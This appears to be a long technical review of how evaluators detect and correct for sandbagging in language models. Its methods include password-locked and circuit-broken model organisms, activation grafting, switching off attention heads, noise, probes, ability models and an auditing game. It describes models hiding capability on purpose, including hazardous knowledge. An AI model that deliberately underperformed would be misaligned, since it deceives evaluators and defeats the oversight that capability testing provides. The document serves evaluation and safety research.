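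Grafting at five chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on average in each of the eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random changes recovered at most 1%. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging runs were enough to find the direction, and these did not have to come from the subject under test. In models trained to sandbag on both subjects, a direction found with school science questions also recovered hazardous biology knowledge.

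The direction depended on how the sandbagging arose. A direction from prompted sandbagging recovered about 0% of the performance gap in password-locked models. If the evaluator's honest and sandbagging runs come from a different kind of sandbagging than the tested model's, a failed intervention is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Grafting also failed on circuit-broken models. On one released by other researchers, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared only the scores the model gave to the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent answers recovered 35% of the gap. Evaluators should therefore check the written output as well as the chosen letter.

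In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used 40 questions with known answers instead of honest runs. They searched for a single vector that, when added to the model's activations on all of these questions, pushes the model towards ranking the correct option first. On new questions, the vector raised the mean accuracy of six sandbagging models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% after fine-tuning and 92% for the honest models. The starting accuracy of 5% already pointed to hidden knowledge, because guessing on these four-option questions would give about 25%, so a model that sandbagged at 25% would be a harder test.

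### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the parts of a model whose activity changes most during sandbagging. They gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the same 400 MMLU questions under an honest prompt and under one that rewarded wrong answers. They recorded each attention head's output at the last token before the answer.

They then measured how strongly each pair of heads varied together across the questions. Because each output is a list of numbers, they used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sums of two lists that correlate most strongly. They combined the resulting correlations ρ into one score for each pair:

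S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 adds 0.83 to the score and a correlation of 0.5 adds only 0.14, so strong correlations dominate the score. The researchers built one graph for honest runs and one for sandbagging runs, keeping the top 25% of pairs as links in each. Both graphs have the same number of links, so they can differ only in which pairs are linked.

The researchers used standard algorithms to divide the heads into communities, which are groups with many links among themselves, based on honest runs on separate questions. They then kept these communities fixed. For each head, they counted its links within its own community and divided by the number of other heads in the model. Under sandbagging, the average fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four algorithms, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. In Mistral-24B, for example, it fell from 7.0% to 5.9% with one algorithm.

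Rewording the honest prompt changed the average by at most 0.24 points. Prompts that asked for random answers or refusals, tried in only two models, also had small effects. The drop therefore seems to reflect something more specific than a change of prompt, possibly the process of choosing a wrong answer.

The researchers next selected the heads that lost the most links, drawing from each community in proportion to its size, and set those heads' outputs to zero at the last prompt token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the sandbagging prompt. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

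| Model and benchmark | No intervention | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.25 | 22.40 | 53.00 |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 24.75 | 22.15 | 45.50 |
| Mistral-24B, ARC-Challenge | 16.50 | 14.05 | 60.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.25 | 27.05 | 64.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.25 | 28.10 | 61.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 17.75 | 16.90 | 81.50 |

In all 16 combinations, the selected heads recovered more than the average of 20 random sets, including sets with the same number of heads in each layer and sets with similarly well-connected heads. The largest loss of accuracy under the honest prompt was 1.25 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the choice of heads matters and that the intervention does little harm. The size of the gain is less certain, because on all 13,228 MMLU test questions, three versions of the method raised Mistral-24B's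 accuracy by 12 to 18 points, well below the 29 points in the table.

Finding the attention heads required paired honest and sandbagging runs. An evaluator who can make a model answer honestly on a subject already knows its honest score and doesn't need the intervention. The method is more useful if heads found on one subject work on another, as the heads found with MMLU questions did on WMDP and ARC-Challenge. But the same prompt caused the sandbagging on all three. If a model hid only its knowledge of weapons, an evaluator might not be able to get both an honest run and a sandbagging run on the same questions.

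For password-locked models, the researchers treated prefilled runs as the honest condition and did not use the password. Prefilling accounted for nearly all of the recovered accuracy. Switching off the selected heads as well raised accuracy from 57.0% to 57.6% in one model and left it at 50.3% in the other.

Another variant, GraphLearned, uses correct answers to train a small adjustment to each selected head. With four examples, it raised Mistral-24B's MMLU accuracy to 71.4%. Training random heads the same way raised accuracy to 55.1%, about two-thirds of the gain, so much of the improvement came from the training rather than the choice of heads. On the password-locked models, GraphLearned reached 52.3% and 51.6%, far above noise but no better overall than the prefill, which needs no training. Because GraphLearned learns from correct answers, its success is the same kind of evidence as success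 after fine-tuning.

### Gains in models that hide nothing

Before attributing a gain to suppression, an evaluator has to know how much the same intervention helps an ordinary model. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one constant vector per layer on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Nobody had told or trained the models to underperform, and mean accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks still rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the model, reached 74.5%.

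Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models already had the expertise and that the trained vector only helped them use it. If so, the gain shows under-elicitation of the kind a poor prompt causes, which the evaluator should not call sandbagging. But a trained vector can also store new information. In two of their experiments, the models had to learn an arbitrary letter cipher or table of words, and trained vectors did as well as LoRA. A gain on the training questions could therefore come from answers stored in the vector. This is much less likely on new factual questions, because the vector is the same for every question and was never fitted to those answers.

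Random noise can help ordinary models too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, which is within the range that Tice and colleagues used. Some noisy versions did better than the original on reasoning tasks, and the share that did grew with model size. Noise that helped on one task tended to hurt on others, and part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

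*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports substantial gains without changing the model's weights. The method creates different versions of the model by adding a fixed random bias to the scores it gives to possible next tokens, then takes a vote among the versions that did best on a small validation set. An improvement found by trying many random changes and keeping the best therefore does not show that the noise broke a mechanism that was suppressing answers.

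These results contradict the premise that noise almost never helps an honest model, but they don't account for the large gains of 2024. Mistral-7B improved by at most 7% on the three multiple-choice benchmarks under honest prompts, but by 52% to 148% under sandbagging prompts. A small gain after noise is therefore uninformative, and a large one still needs comparison with unsuppressed models of similar size, since Gan and Isola found that larger models benefit more often.

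### Damage that hides a recovery

Steering can also lower scores on tasks unrelated to its purpose. Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the strongest steering that kept the loss on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within a limit, then tested that setting on new questions.

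With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of the 24 settings that steered at all still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that some failures at the 1-point limit may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage.

Settings chosen with the 3-point limit still caused losses elsewhere. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by 10.2 points on average, although only 14 of 56 conditions showed clear evidence of a drop. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%.

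If an honest model starts at 75%, a loss of 10.2 points is about half a logit. If an intervention did the same damage to a sandbagging model while removing half a logit of suppression, the model's score would stay the same even though the intervention had worked. An unchanged score could also mean that there was no suppression, or that the evaluator chose the wrong direction or strength.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of changing behaviour on two Gemma models. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects on language quality, capability and safety. Any activation-level method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more side effects. Some weak interventions raised scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gains. So a direction unrelated to sandbagging can still produce a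 small improvement.

Both studies steered towards general behaviours, so their figures may not apply to directions that undo suppression. The small loss in honest performance in the attention-head experiment suggests that a well-aimed intervention can be nearly harmless. But when Le and colleagues used grafting on a general-purpose model with locked coding ability, it recovered 39% of the gap and lowered the unlocked model's success rate by 22 points, so evaluators have to measure the damage in each case.

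### The best of many runs

Trying many interventions and reporting the highest score inflates the estimate, just as picking the best of many prompts does. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 equally good noisy versions of a model on about 250 questions each, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore expected to be 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points too high, even if none of the noise helped.

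The bias grows slowly with the number of runs, to about 7.5 points for 100 and 9.1 for 500. The 2024 noise experiments compared 505 settings, testing each of 101 strengths with five sets of noise. All the runs used the same questions, and weak noise barely changes a model, so the runs' errors were not independent and the bias relative to the unmodified model was probably smaller than 9 points.

Selection cannot explain every gain. If noise had left Mistral Large with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the probability of solving all 30 would be about 5 in a million, and the probability of doing so at least once in 505 attempts would be less than 0.3%. But 30 out of 30 is also compatible with a true success rate of around 90%, so the noise may not have restored the model's full performance.

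As with prompts, the remedy is to choose the intervention on one set of questions and score it on another. All 24 settings that Raj chose under the 1-point limit met it on the questions used to choose them, but 15 did not meet it on new questions. Splitting 250 questions in half raises the standard error of the final score to a little over 4 points, but choosing the best run no longer biases the score.

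Testing on held-out questions removes the selection bias but doesn't show why a score rose. To find out, the evaluator needs to compare the result with the effect of random interventions of the same kind and size on the suspect model, such as random directions of equal length or random heads from the same layers. The evaluator also needs to compare it with the effect of the chosen intervention on a model known to be honest. All scores in the table below come from held-out questions.

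| Suspect model | Random interventions | Honest model | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No effect | No effect or a fall | The intervention removed suppression |
| Rises | No effect | Rises as much | The intervention helps with the task or format |
| Rises | Rise as much | Any result | Any disturbance helps, perhaps by moving answers from below chance towards guessing |
| No change | No effect | Falls | Unclear, because damage may have cancelled a recovery |
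| No change | No effect | No effect | No suppression, or the wrong intervention |

The honest model also provides an estimate of the damage. If the suspect model gains 1 logit and the honest model loses 0.5, the intervention removed about 1.5 logits of suppression, assuming it damages both models equally. In experiments, the honest model is usually the same model with an honest prompt or the password. An evaluator of a newly released model has no such version and must use a similar model, or the same model on tasks it has no apparent reason to fail. The estimate is then less certain, because a steering vector that is harmless in one model or subject may be harmful in another.

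## Adding internal measurements to the ability model

A score under intervention comes from a modified model, and a probe's reading has no natural unit, so an evaluator who uses either to estimate the model's ability, θ, has to state how it depends on θ. An observable quantity that varies with a hidden one in a known way is called an indicator of it. Right answers under proper elicitation are indicators of θ, and internal measurements may be too if they meet certain conditions.

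### One ability, three measurements

Suppose model i answers item j in ordinary runs (k = 0) and under an activation-level intervention (k = 1), and a probe gives an average reading M_i over the whole test. The evaluator can write

logit P_ijk = a_j(θ_i − b_j) − δ_ijk

M_i = κ + λθ_i + e_i

The ordinary and intervened answers have the same ability, difficulties and discriminations but different shifts. The shift under intervention, δ_ij1, includes any damage the intervention does. In the second line, κ (kappa) is the expected reading at an ability of zero, λ (lambda) is how much the reading rises per logit of ability, and e_i is error.

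The two sets of answers do not determine ability by themselves. In the 20-item test used earlier, a model with θ = 1 that loses 2 logits on every item has an estimated ability of −1. If an intervention removes 1.5 logits of the shift, the model solves 62% of the items and the estimate rises to 0.5. The evaluator knows that the shift fell by 1.5 logits, but not how much of it remains. An ability of 0.5 with no remaining shift would produce the same answers, and so would an ability of 3 with a remaining shift of 2.5 logits.

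A probe's readings can correlate well with ability across reference models and still give only a rough estimate of one model's ability. Suppose the abilities of fully elicited reference models have a standard deviation of 1, the average probe reading at ability θ is 0.60 + 0.10θ, and individual readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.08. The readings then correlate with ability at 0.78. A reading of 0.70 from the suspect model gives an estimate of θ = 1 with a standard error of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, so the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6. Combining the reading with the intervened answers, and treating every non-negative remaining shift as equally plausible, gives an interval of about 0.2 to 2.7.

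This works only if suppression doesn't change the reading. If suppression lowers M_i by some amount γ (gamma), the evaluator can add c to the ability, c to every shift and λc to γ without changing any prediction. In the example, a drop of 0.1 in the reading would lower the estimate by a full logit, and the evaluator couldn't detect the error from the data.

### Conditions for a valid indicator

An indicator has to vary with ability across models whose ability is already known. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in strong and weak models fails this condition because its λ is zero.

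The measurement must also not add any ability. Fitting an intervention to correct answers can teach the model something, and a probe fitted the same way can do part of the task itself.

The relation between the indicator and θ must be the same in suppressed and unsuppressed models. Evaluators can check this only on model organisms. The result may not hold for the suspect model, just as steering directions from prompted sandbagging did not work on password-locked models.

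Finally, the indicator's errors have to be independent of the errors in the answers. If the answers and the probe each give an estimate with a standard error of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.35 when the errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.8, perhaps because the same misleading wording affects both, the average has a standard error of 0.47, so the probe adds very little.

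Two measurements can be on different scales even if their formulas use the same θ. In the MMLU data that Takayama and Shimizu combined, 22 models had both reported probabilities and right-or-wrong answers, and the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference probably comes from the format. A model that gives the correct option a 60% probability on every question scores 60% by probability, but 100% if the evaluator counts its most probable option as its answer. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities to answers this way, the resulting accuracy was much closer to the accuracy in the right-or-wrong data. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, so no single constant could correct them.

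### Repeated answers to one item

The formula for the answers assumes local independence. Li and colleagues checked this across different questions with Yen's Q3, the correlation between the results on two questions after subtracting the results predicted from ability. Q3 averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.002 on GSM8K, and an adjusted version exceeded 0.20 for only about 1% of HellaSwag question pairs.

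A model's ordinary and intervened answers to the same question are closely related, because the model can be better or worse at that question than its overall ability suggests. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* found that two variants of Llama-3-70B differed by only seven right answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet one did better on adjective order and the other on logical deduction. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) split 50 answers by Qwen3-8B to each item into two random halves. On all six benchmarks, halves from the same item resembled each other more than halves from different items did.

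The answer model therefore needs an item-specific term:

logit P_ijk = a_j(θ_i − b_j) + u_ij − δ_ijk

Here u_ij is model i's advantage or disadvantage on item j, and it averages zero over the items. It has no index k because it stays the same across conditions. Subtracting a model's logit on an item in one condition from its logit in the other cancels u_ij, so paired answers are a good way to measure a change in the shift.

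The term u_ij does not cancel in the estimate of θ. Suppose it has a standard deviation of one logit, and a model answers each of 20 well-targeted items ten times. The standard error of θ is then about 0.27, but a formula that treats the 200 answers as independent gives 0.14. Even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 0.22, and only more items can reduce it further.

Estimating how large u_ij tends to be still requires repeated runs. As *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains, when each combination of item, model and scaffold has only one run, an analyst cannot separate their joint interaction from run-to-run noise. u_ij can also absorb a fault that affects a single item. Giving all items with the same fault label a shared δ, instead of a separate δ for each item, helps separate faults from genuine strengths and weaknesses.

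### Reasoning length as a precedent

The latency-response model of Xu and colleagues already combines answers with a second kind of measurement, the length of a model's reasoning. In the notation used here, it has two parts:

P_ij = Φ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

log T_ij = ω_j − φ_jτ_i + error

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as σ. T_ij is the number of reasoning tokens before the answer, and ω_j reflects how much reasoning the item usually takes. τ_i (tau) is the model's speed, and φ_j is the item's sensitivity to speed. The token count affects the ability estimate only through ρ (rho), the correlation between ability and speed across models, because it does not appear in the formula for right answers.

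Xu and colleagues analysed 138 model configurations on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with a cap of 10,240 reasoning tokens. More able models tended to write more. This correlation was strong on all four sets and stronger on the harder ones.

They also derived how much precision reasoning length adds to the ability estimate. This precision, which is one over the estimate's variance, equals 1/(1 − ρ²) plus the information from the answers. The first term is 1 when ρ is zero and 2.8 when ρ is −0.8, the value in their simulations. The extra 1.8 is worth about three well-targeted items with a discrimination of 1, however many reasoning lengths the evaluator records, so length helps most on short tests.

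On 100 problems from the three smaller sets, the latency-response model predicted held-out answers with a mean absolute error of 0.183, compared with 0.269 for ordinary IRT. When the researchers divided the largest set into five parts, each language model's ability estimates varied 14% less between parts than under ordinary IRT. The prediction result is better evidence because any stable habit, such as wordiness, would make estimates more consistent even if it didn't reflect ability.

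Using reasoning length to estimate ability can change which of two models ranks higher. On the 30 problems of AIME25, a version of Qwen3-30B trained for long reasoning solved 15 and the ordinary instruction-following version solved 14, but the latency-response model ranked the instruction-following version higher. Xu and colleagues attribute this to that version's longer reasoning, which averaged 5,922 tokens, compared with 5,168 for the version trained for long reasoning. Qwen3-32B also solved 14 and averaged 8,333 tokens, but ranked below both. An evaluator who wants to know which problems a model can solve may reasonably object to giving a model credit for tokens that produced no extra solutions.

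The correlation also determines how much a prompt for brief answers lowers the ability estimate. With ρ = −0.8, the expected ability before the evaluator looks at any answers is 0.8 for a model one standard deviation slower than average and −0.8 for a model one standard deviation faster. If the prompt moves a model from the slower speed to the faster one, and the answers provide information of 10, the shorter reasoning lowers the ability estimate by about 0.35, in addition to any loss from wrong answers. Long reasoning raises the estimate, even if the model uses it to choose a wrong answer.

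### Knowing, recognising and producing

A correctness probe reads the model's activations, so it might detect knowledge that neither the answers nor their length reveals. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, who wrote particular books, musicians' record labels and products' manufacturers. Each model generated about 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher.

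Three of the scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities. They were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked to check it. The fourth was a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question and a candidate answer. In all 12 combinations of model and topic, the probe measured more knowledge than the best output-based method. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

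One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave a high probability to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to check answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% probability of being correct. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

A model has to write an answer without help to produce it, but only has to pick it out from candidates to recognise it. Knowing an answer is harder to define. Gekhman and colleagues equate it with ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they acknowledge that it may also require knowing related facts. For example, knowing that Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France.

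A probe measures whether a classifier can recognise the correct answer from the model's activations. That measurement is relevant to θ on a multiple-choice test, where the items require only recognition. On a test where the model has to write the answer, adding a probe can make the estimate of θ too high. In about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never written it. Using the probe to choose among the generated answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added missing correct answers to the candidates, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that.

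### When the probe supplies the skill

Evaluators train correctness probes on examples labelled right or wrong, and a probe can learn from these labels the skill it is supposed to detect in the model. Suppose a model's activations encode two numbers, x and y, but the model never compares them. A linear probe trained to predict which number is larger can learn to calculate x − y, and will then classify new pairs correctly. The probe is doing the comparison, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model can compare numbers.

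This risk is smaller for isolated facts, because learning who married one person does not reveal who married another. Gekhman and colleagues also filtered their training data to avoid overlap with the test facts. A probe for mathematics or logic is harder to interpret, because a rule learned from the training questions can work on new ones.

The training examples also affect what a probe learns. If the wrong answers are invented, the probe may learn which answers the model assigns high probability. If the examples are the model's own right and wrong answers to different questions, the probe may learn whether the model knows the topic. Neither would help much in choosing between answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also generated. They did not test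 whether the other methods would have failed. A model suspected of sandbagging may give few correct answers in the suspect subject. The evaluator may then have to train the probe on another subject and assume that it works equally well on both.

### A model that always says yes

An evaluator can sometimes recover most of the hidden performance from output probabilities alone. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

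A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures that were not in its training data. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Villuri and colleagues then examined the margin, which is the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no". It needed no training and had an AUC of 0.887. The model gave higher margins to valid conclusions, but the final answers lost nearly all of this information because every margin was positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes to "no". Subtracting one constant from every margin raised accuracy to 81.0%. The researchers fitted this constant on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth, holding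 out each structure in turn. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin close to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in this model, but only 0.010 in a 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one. Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to diagnose the problem when the answers are uninformative.

| Margin | Probe | Diagnosis |
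|---|---|---|
| Ranks well | Ranks well | The threshold is wrong, and one constant can correct it |
| Near chance | Ranks well | The activations contain a verdict that the output does not express |
| Near chance | Near chance | The probe detects no further verdict |

A task about an ant moving on a grid tested whether the probe would indicate knowledge the model didn't have. The model had to say whether a stated final position was correct, and again it always said yes. After four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost no knowledge to recover. After two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer.

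Some of the probe's success on the logic task came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones but swapped their roles, the AUC was only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the activations reflect the logical relation. In a separate experiment where the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better.

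A wrong threshold does not readily explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. They compared candidate answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every candidate's score does not change the ranking unless the scores get so high that rounding creates ties. The two studies also tested different skills. A model may leave more of its knowledge out of its output when recalling obscure facts than when checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt. For the joint model, it makes sense to try the margin as an indicator first and add a probe only if the probe improves the estimate.

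### Readings that reflect the question

A probe's output may also reflect how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's activations, and others used the activations of a different model given the same question. The main tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

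On the full datasets, probes trained on one model's activations generally predicted another model's correctness about as well as probes trained on that other model's own activations. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that detects easy questions will work for most models.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over another model's, statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from retrieving facts. On mathematical questions there was no advantage, and another model's activations sometimes predicted better. Adding a 32-billion-parameter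 model gave similar results, although the advantage was less consistent on one factual dataset.

Such a probe mostly measures the difficulty b_j, which the evaluator already knows from calibration, so it adds little information about θ_i. Also, if the evaluator trains the probe on a suppressed model's marks, it learns to predict low marks, which then appear to confirm the low ability estimate. The labels should instead indicate whether a given answer is true, which does not depend on how the model performed.

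Probes that read the activations while the model is answering have more information to use. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined 412 responses that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. A probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier that used the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Only 45 of the responses led to wrong answers, so these figures are imprecise. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word-frequency classifier did, and across questions the activation probes did not outperform every text-based predictor.

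### Limits in practice

Probes and activation-level interventions require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models usually don't have. They may get output probabilities, which provided nearly all of the information the probe did in the larger models that Villuri and colleagues tested. But those models had no more than 8 billion parameters, and the method requires a single yes-or-no token whose probability evaluators can measure.

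Models are even scarcer for probes than for items, because an evaluator can calibrate a probe only on models with accessible internals and known abilities, which may leave a dozen. In the earlier example, 12 reference models would give a 95% interval for λ of roughly 0.05 to 0.15. Even if κ were known exactly, a reading of 0.70 could then correspond to an ability anywhere from 0.7 to 2, before allowing for error in the reading.

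Readings from different models may not be comparable. Each architecture represents information in its own coordinates, so each model needs its own probe, with its own zero and unit. A high AUC does not make the readings comparable, because it depends only on how a probe ranks answers within one model. Villuri and colleagues' probes had an AUC of 0.989 on both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, so an evaluator could not use AUC to determine which model was more capable.

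The prompt can affect internal measurements more than the choice of model does. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number. The generalizability coefficient, which shows how reliably a measurement ranks models, was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because models reacted differently to the text around each item. Using unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, while averaging over unlimited versions of the surrounding text would raise it to 0.541.

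Comparing probe results within one model avoids some of these problems. An evaluator can train a probe on harmless chemistry questions, where the model seems to perform normally, and apply it to dangerous chemistry questions with the same prompt and answer format. If the probe identifies the right answers equally well on both sets but the model's accuracy is much lower on the dangerous one, suppression becomes more likely. The evaluator still has to assume that the probe works the same way on both sets, and should test this on models that answer both openly.

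## Testing corrections on models of known ability

The same answers fit many combinations of ability and shift, so a corrected ability estimate can look convincing and still be wrong. To learn how large the error usually is, an evaluator has to test the correction on models whose ability is already known.

A password-locked model makes this possible. Its answers without the password are the data for the correction, and its score with the password is the target. If a model scores 40% when locked and 70% when unlocked, a method that puts its score at 61% has recovered 70% of the gap:

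R = (corrected score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

For estimating ability, R = 1.5 is as wrong as R = 0.5, although researchers who want to elicit as much performance as possible usually treat a higher R as better.

The target for a correction should be the locked model's own score when unlocked with the password, because adding the lock can damage the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one locked model scored 8 percentage points below the model it was made from on a set of reasoning tasks, with or without the password.

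### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model otherwise. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, MMLU questions and explaining the mistake in a piece of code. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much performance returned.

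On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, this took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one answer letter gives the model much less information than a full solution. These figures come from small models from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how many demonstrations a current model would need.

Poor demonstrations led to underestimates. When Llama-7B, a weaker model that often got the answers wrong, provided the demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password. An evaluator testing a model more capable than the people or models that wrote the demonstrations could therefore underestimate its ability, even after extensive fine-tuning.

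Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

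In another check, fine-tuning the locked models on the weak model's own answers slightly raised correctness on two of the four tasks, although those answers demonstrated little skill. The training itself probably disturbed the lock, so a gain after fine-tuning need not come from the content of the demonstrations.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, added the circuit-broken models described earlier, whose internal activations also differ without the password. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting methods recovered hidden ability from both password-locked and circuit-broken models. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Some of that fine-tuning was anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Anti-refusal training did not improve any model's performance in *Auditing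 Games for Sandbagging*, possibly because the training examples there were less similar to the test.

Hofstätter and colleagues also found activation steering ineffective. Le and colleagues later closed nearly the whole gap in password-locked models with a more precise form of it, so the earlier failure is more likely due to the particular method than to a limit of steering in general.

### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

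Fine-tuning can bring out a locked model's known hidden skill, but it can also teach the model something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that neither rising accuracy nor the number of examples needed cleanly distinguishes the two.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) limited how much training could teach a model by changing very few of its parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter has 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of text. That is far too little to teach a broad subject but could be enough to teach an answer format.

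The target in this experiment was the score after full fine-tuning, which may include skills the model learned during that training. The results therefore show how little training is needed to raise performance, but not whether a method recovers a known ability.

Excess description length is a more direct measure of what a model learned. The researcher adds up the bits needed to encode each training example as training proceeds, then subtracts the bits the final model would need for the same examples. If the totals are 500 and 460 bits, the model absorbed about 40 bits of predictive information. *Bits That Count* reports that when a skill is already present, a few bits in a single example can unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Evaluators could therefore weight a gain as evidence about θ by how much information the model absorbed, rather than by how much training it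 received.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by researchers at AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic, tested whether people could recognise sandbagging without being told which models were doing it. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find them without training the models, then another 80 person-hours in which training was allowed. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. On every task in the game, the honest models had to score no more than 5 points below the models they were made from.

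Without training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger called Oak. They missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and wrongly suspected all three honest models. With training, they classified two correctly, Cedar and one honest model, but missed Oak. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct answers.

One of the honest models was a copy of a small model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The blue team put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95% in both rounds, partly because they expected a larger model to do better. (To win, the team had to report at least 90% confidence in each sandbagger, so they probably exaggerated their confidence.) A statistical correction that used model size to predict ability could make the same mistake.

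The most effective technique was fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the task where Oak underperformed, so the researchers obtained that result after the game. The technique often overestimated ability. It raised Oak's score on cybersecurity challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so R was about 2.7. Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password.

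The excess may have arisen because the demonstration taught the models something, or because the password did not bring out their full ability. The team also ran many passes over the demonstration and kept the version that gained most on the evaluation, which biases the result upwards.

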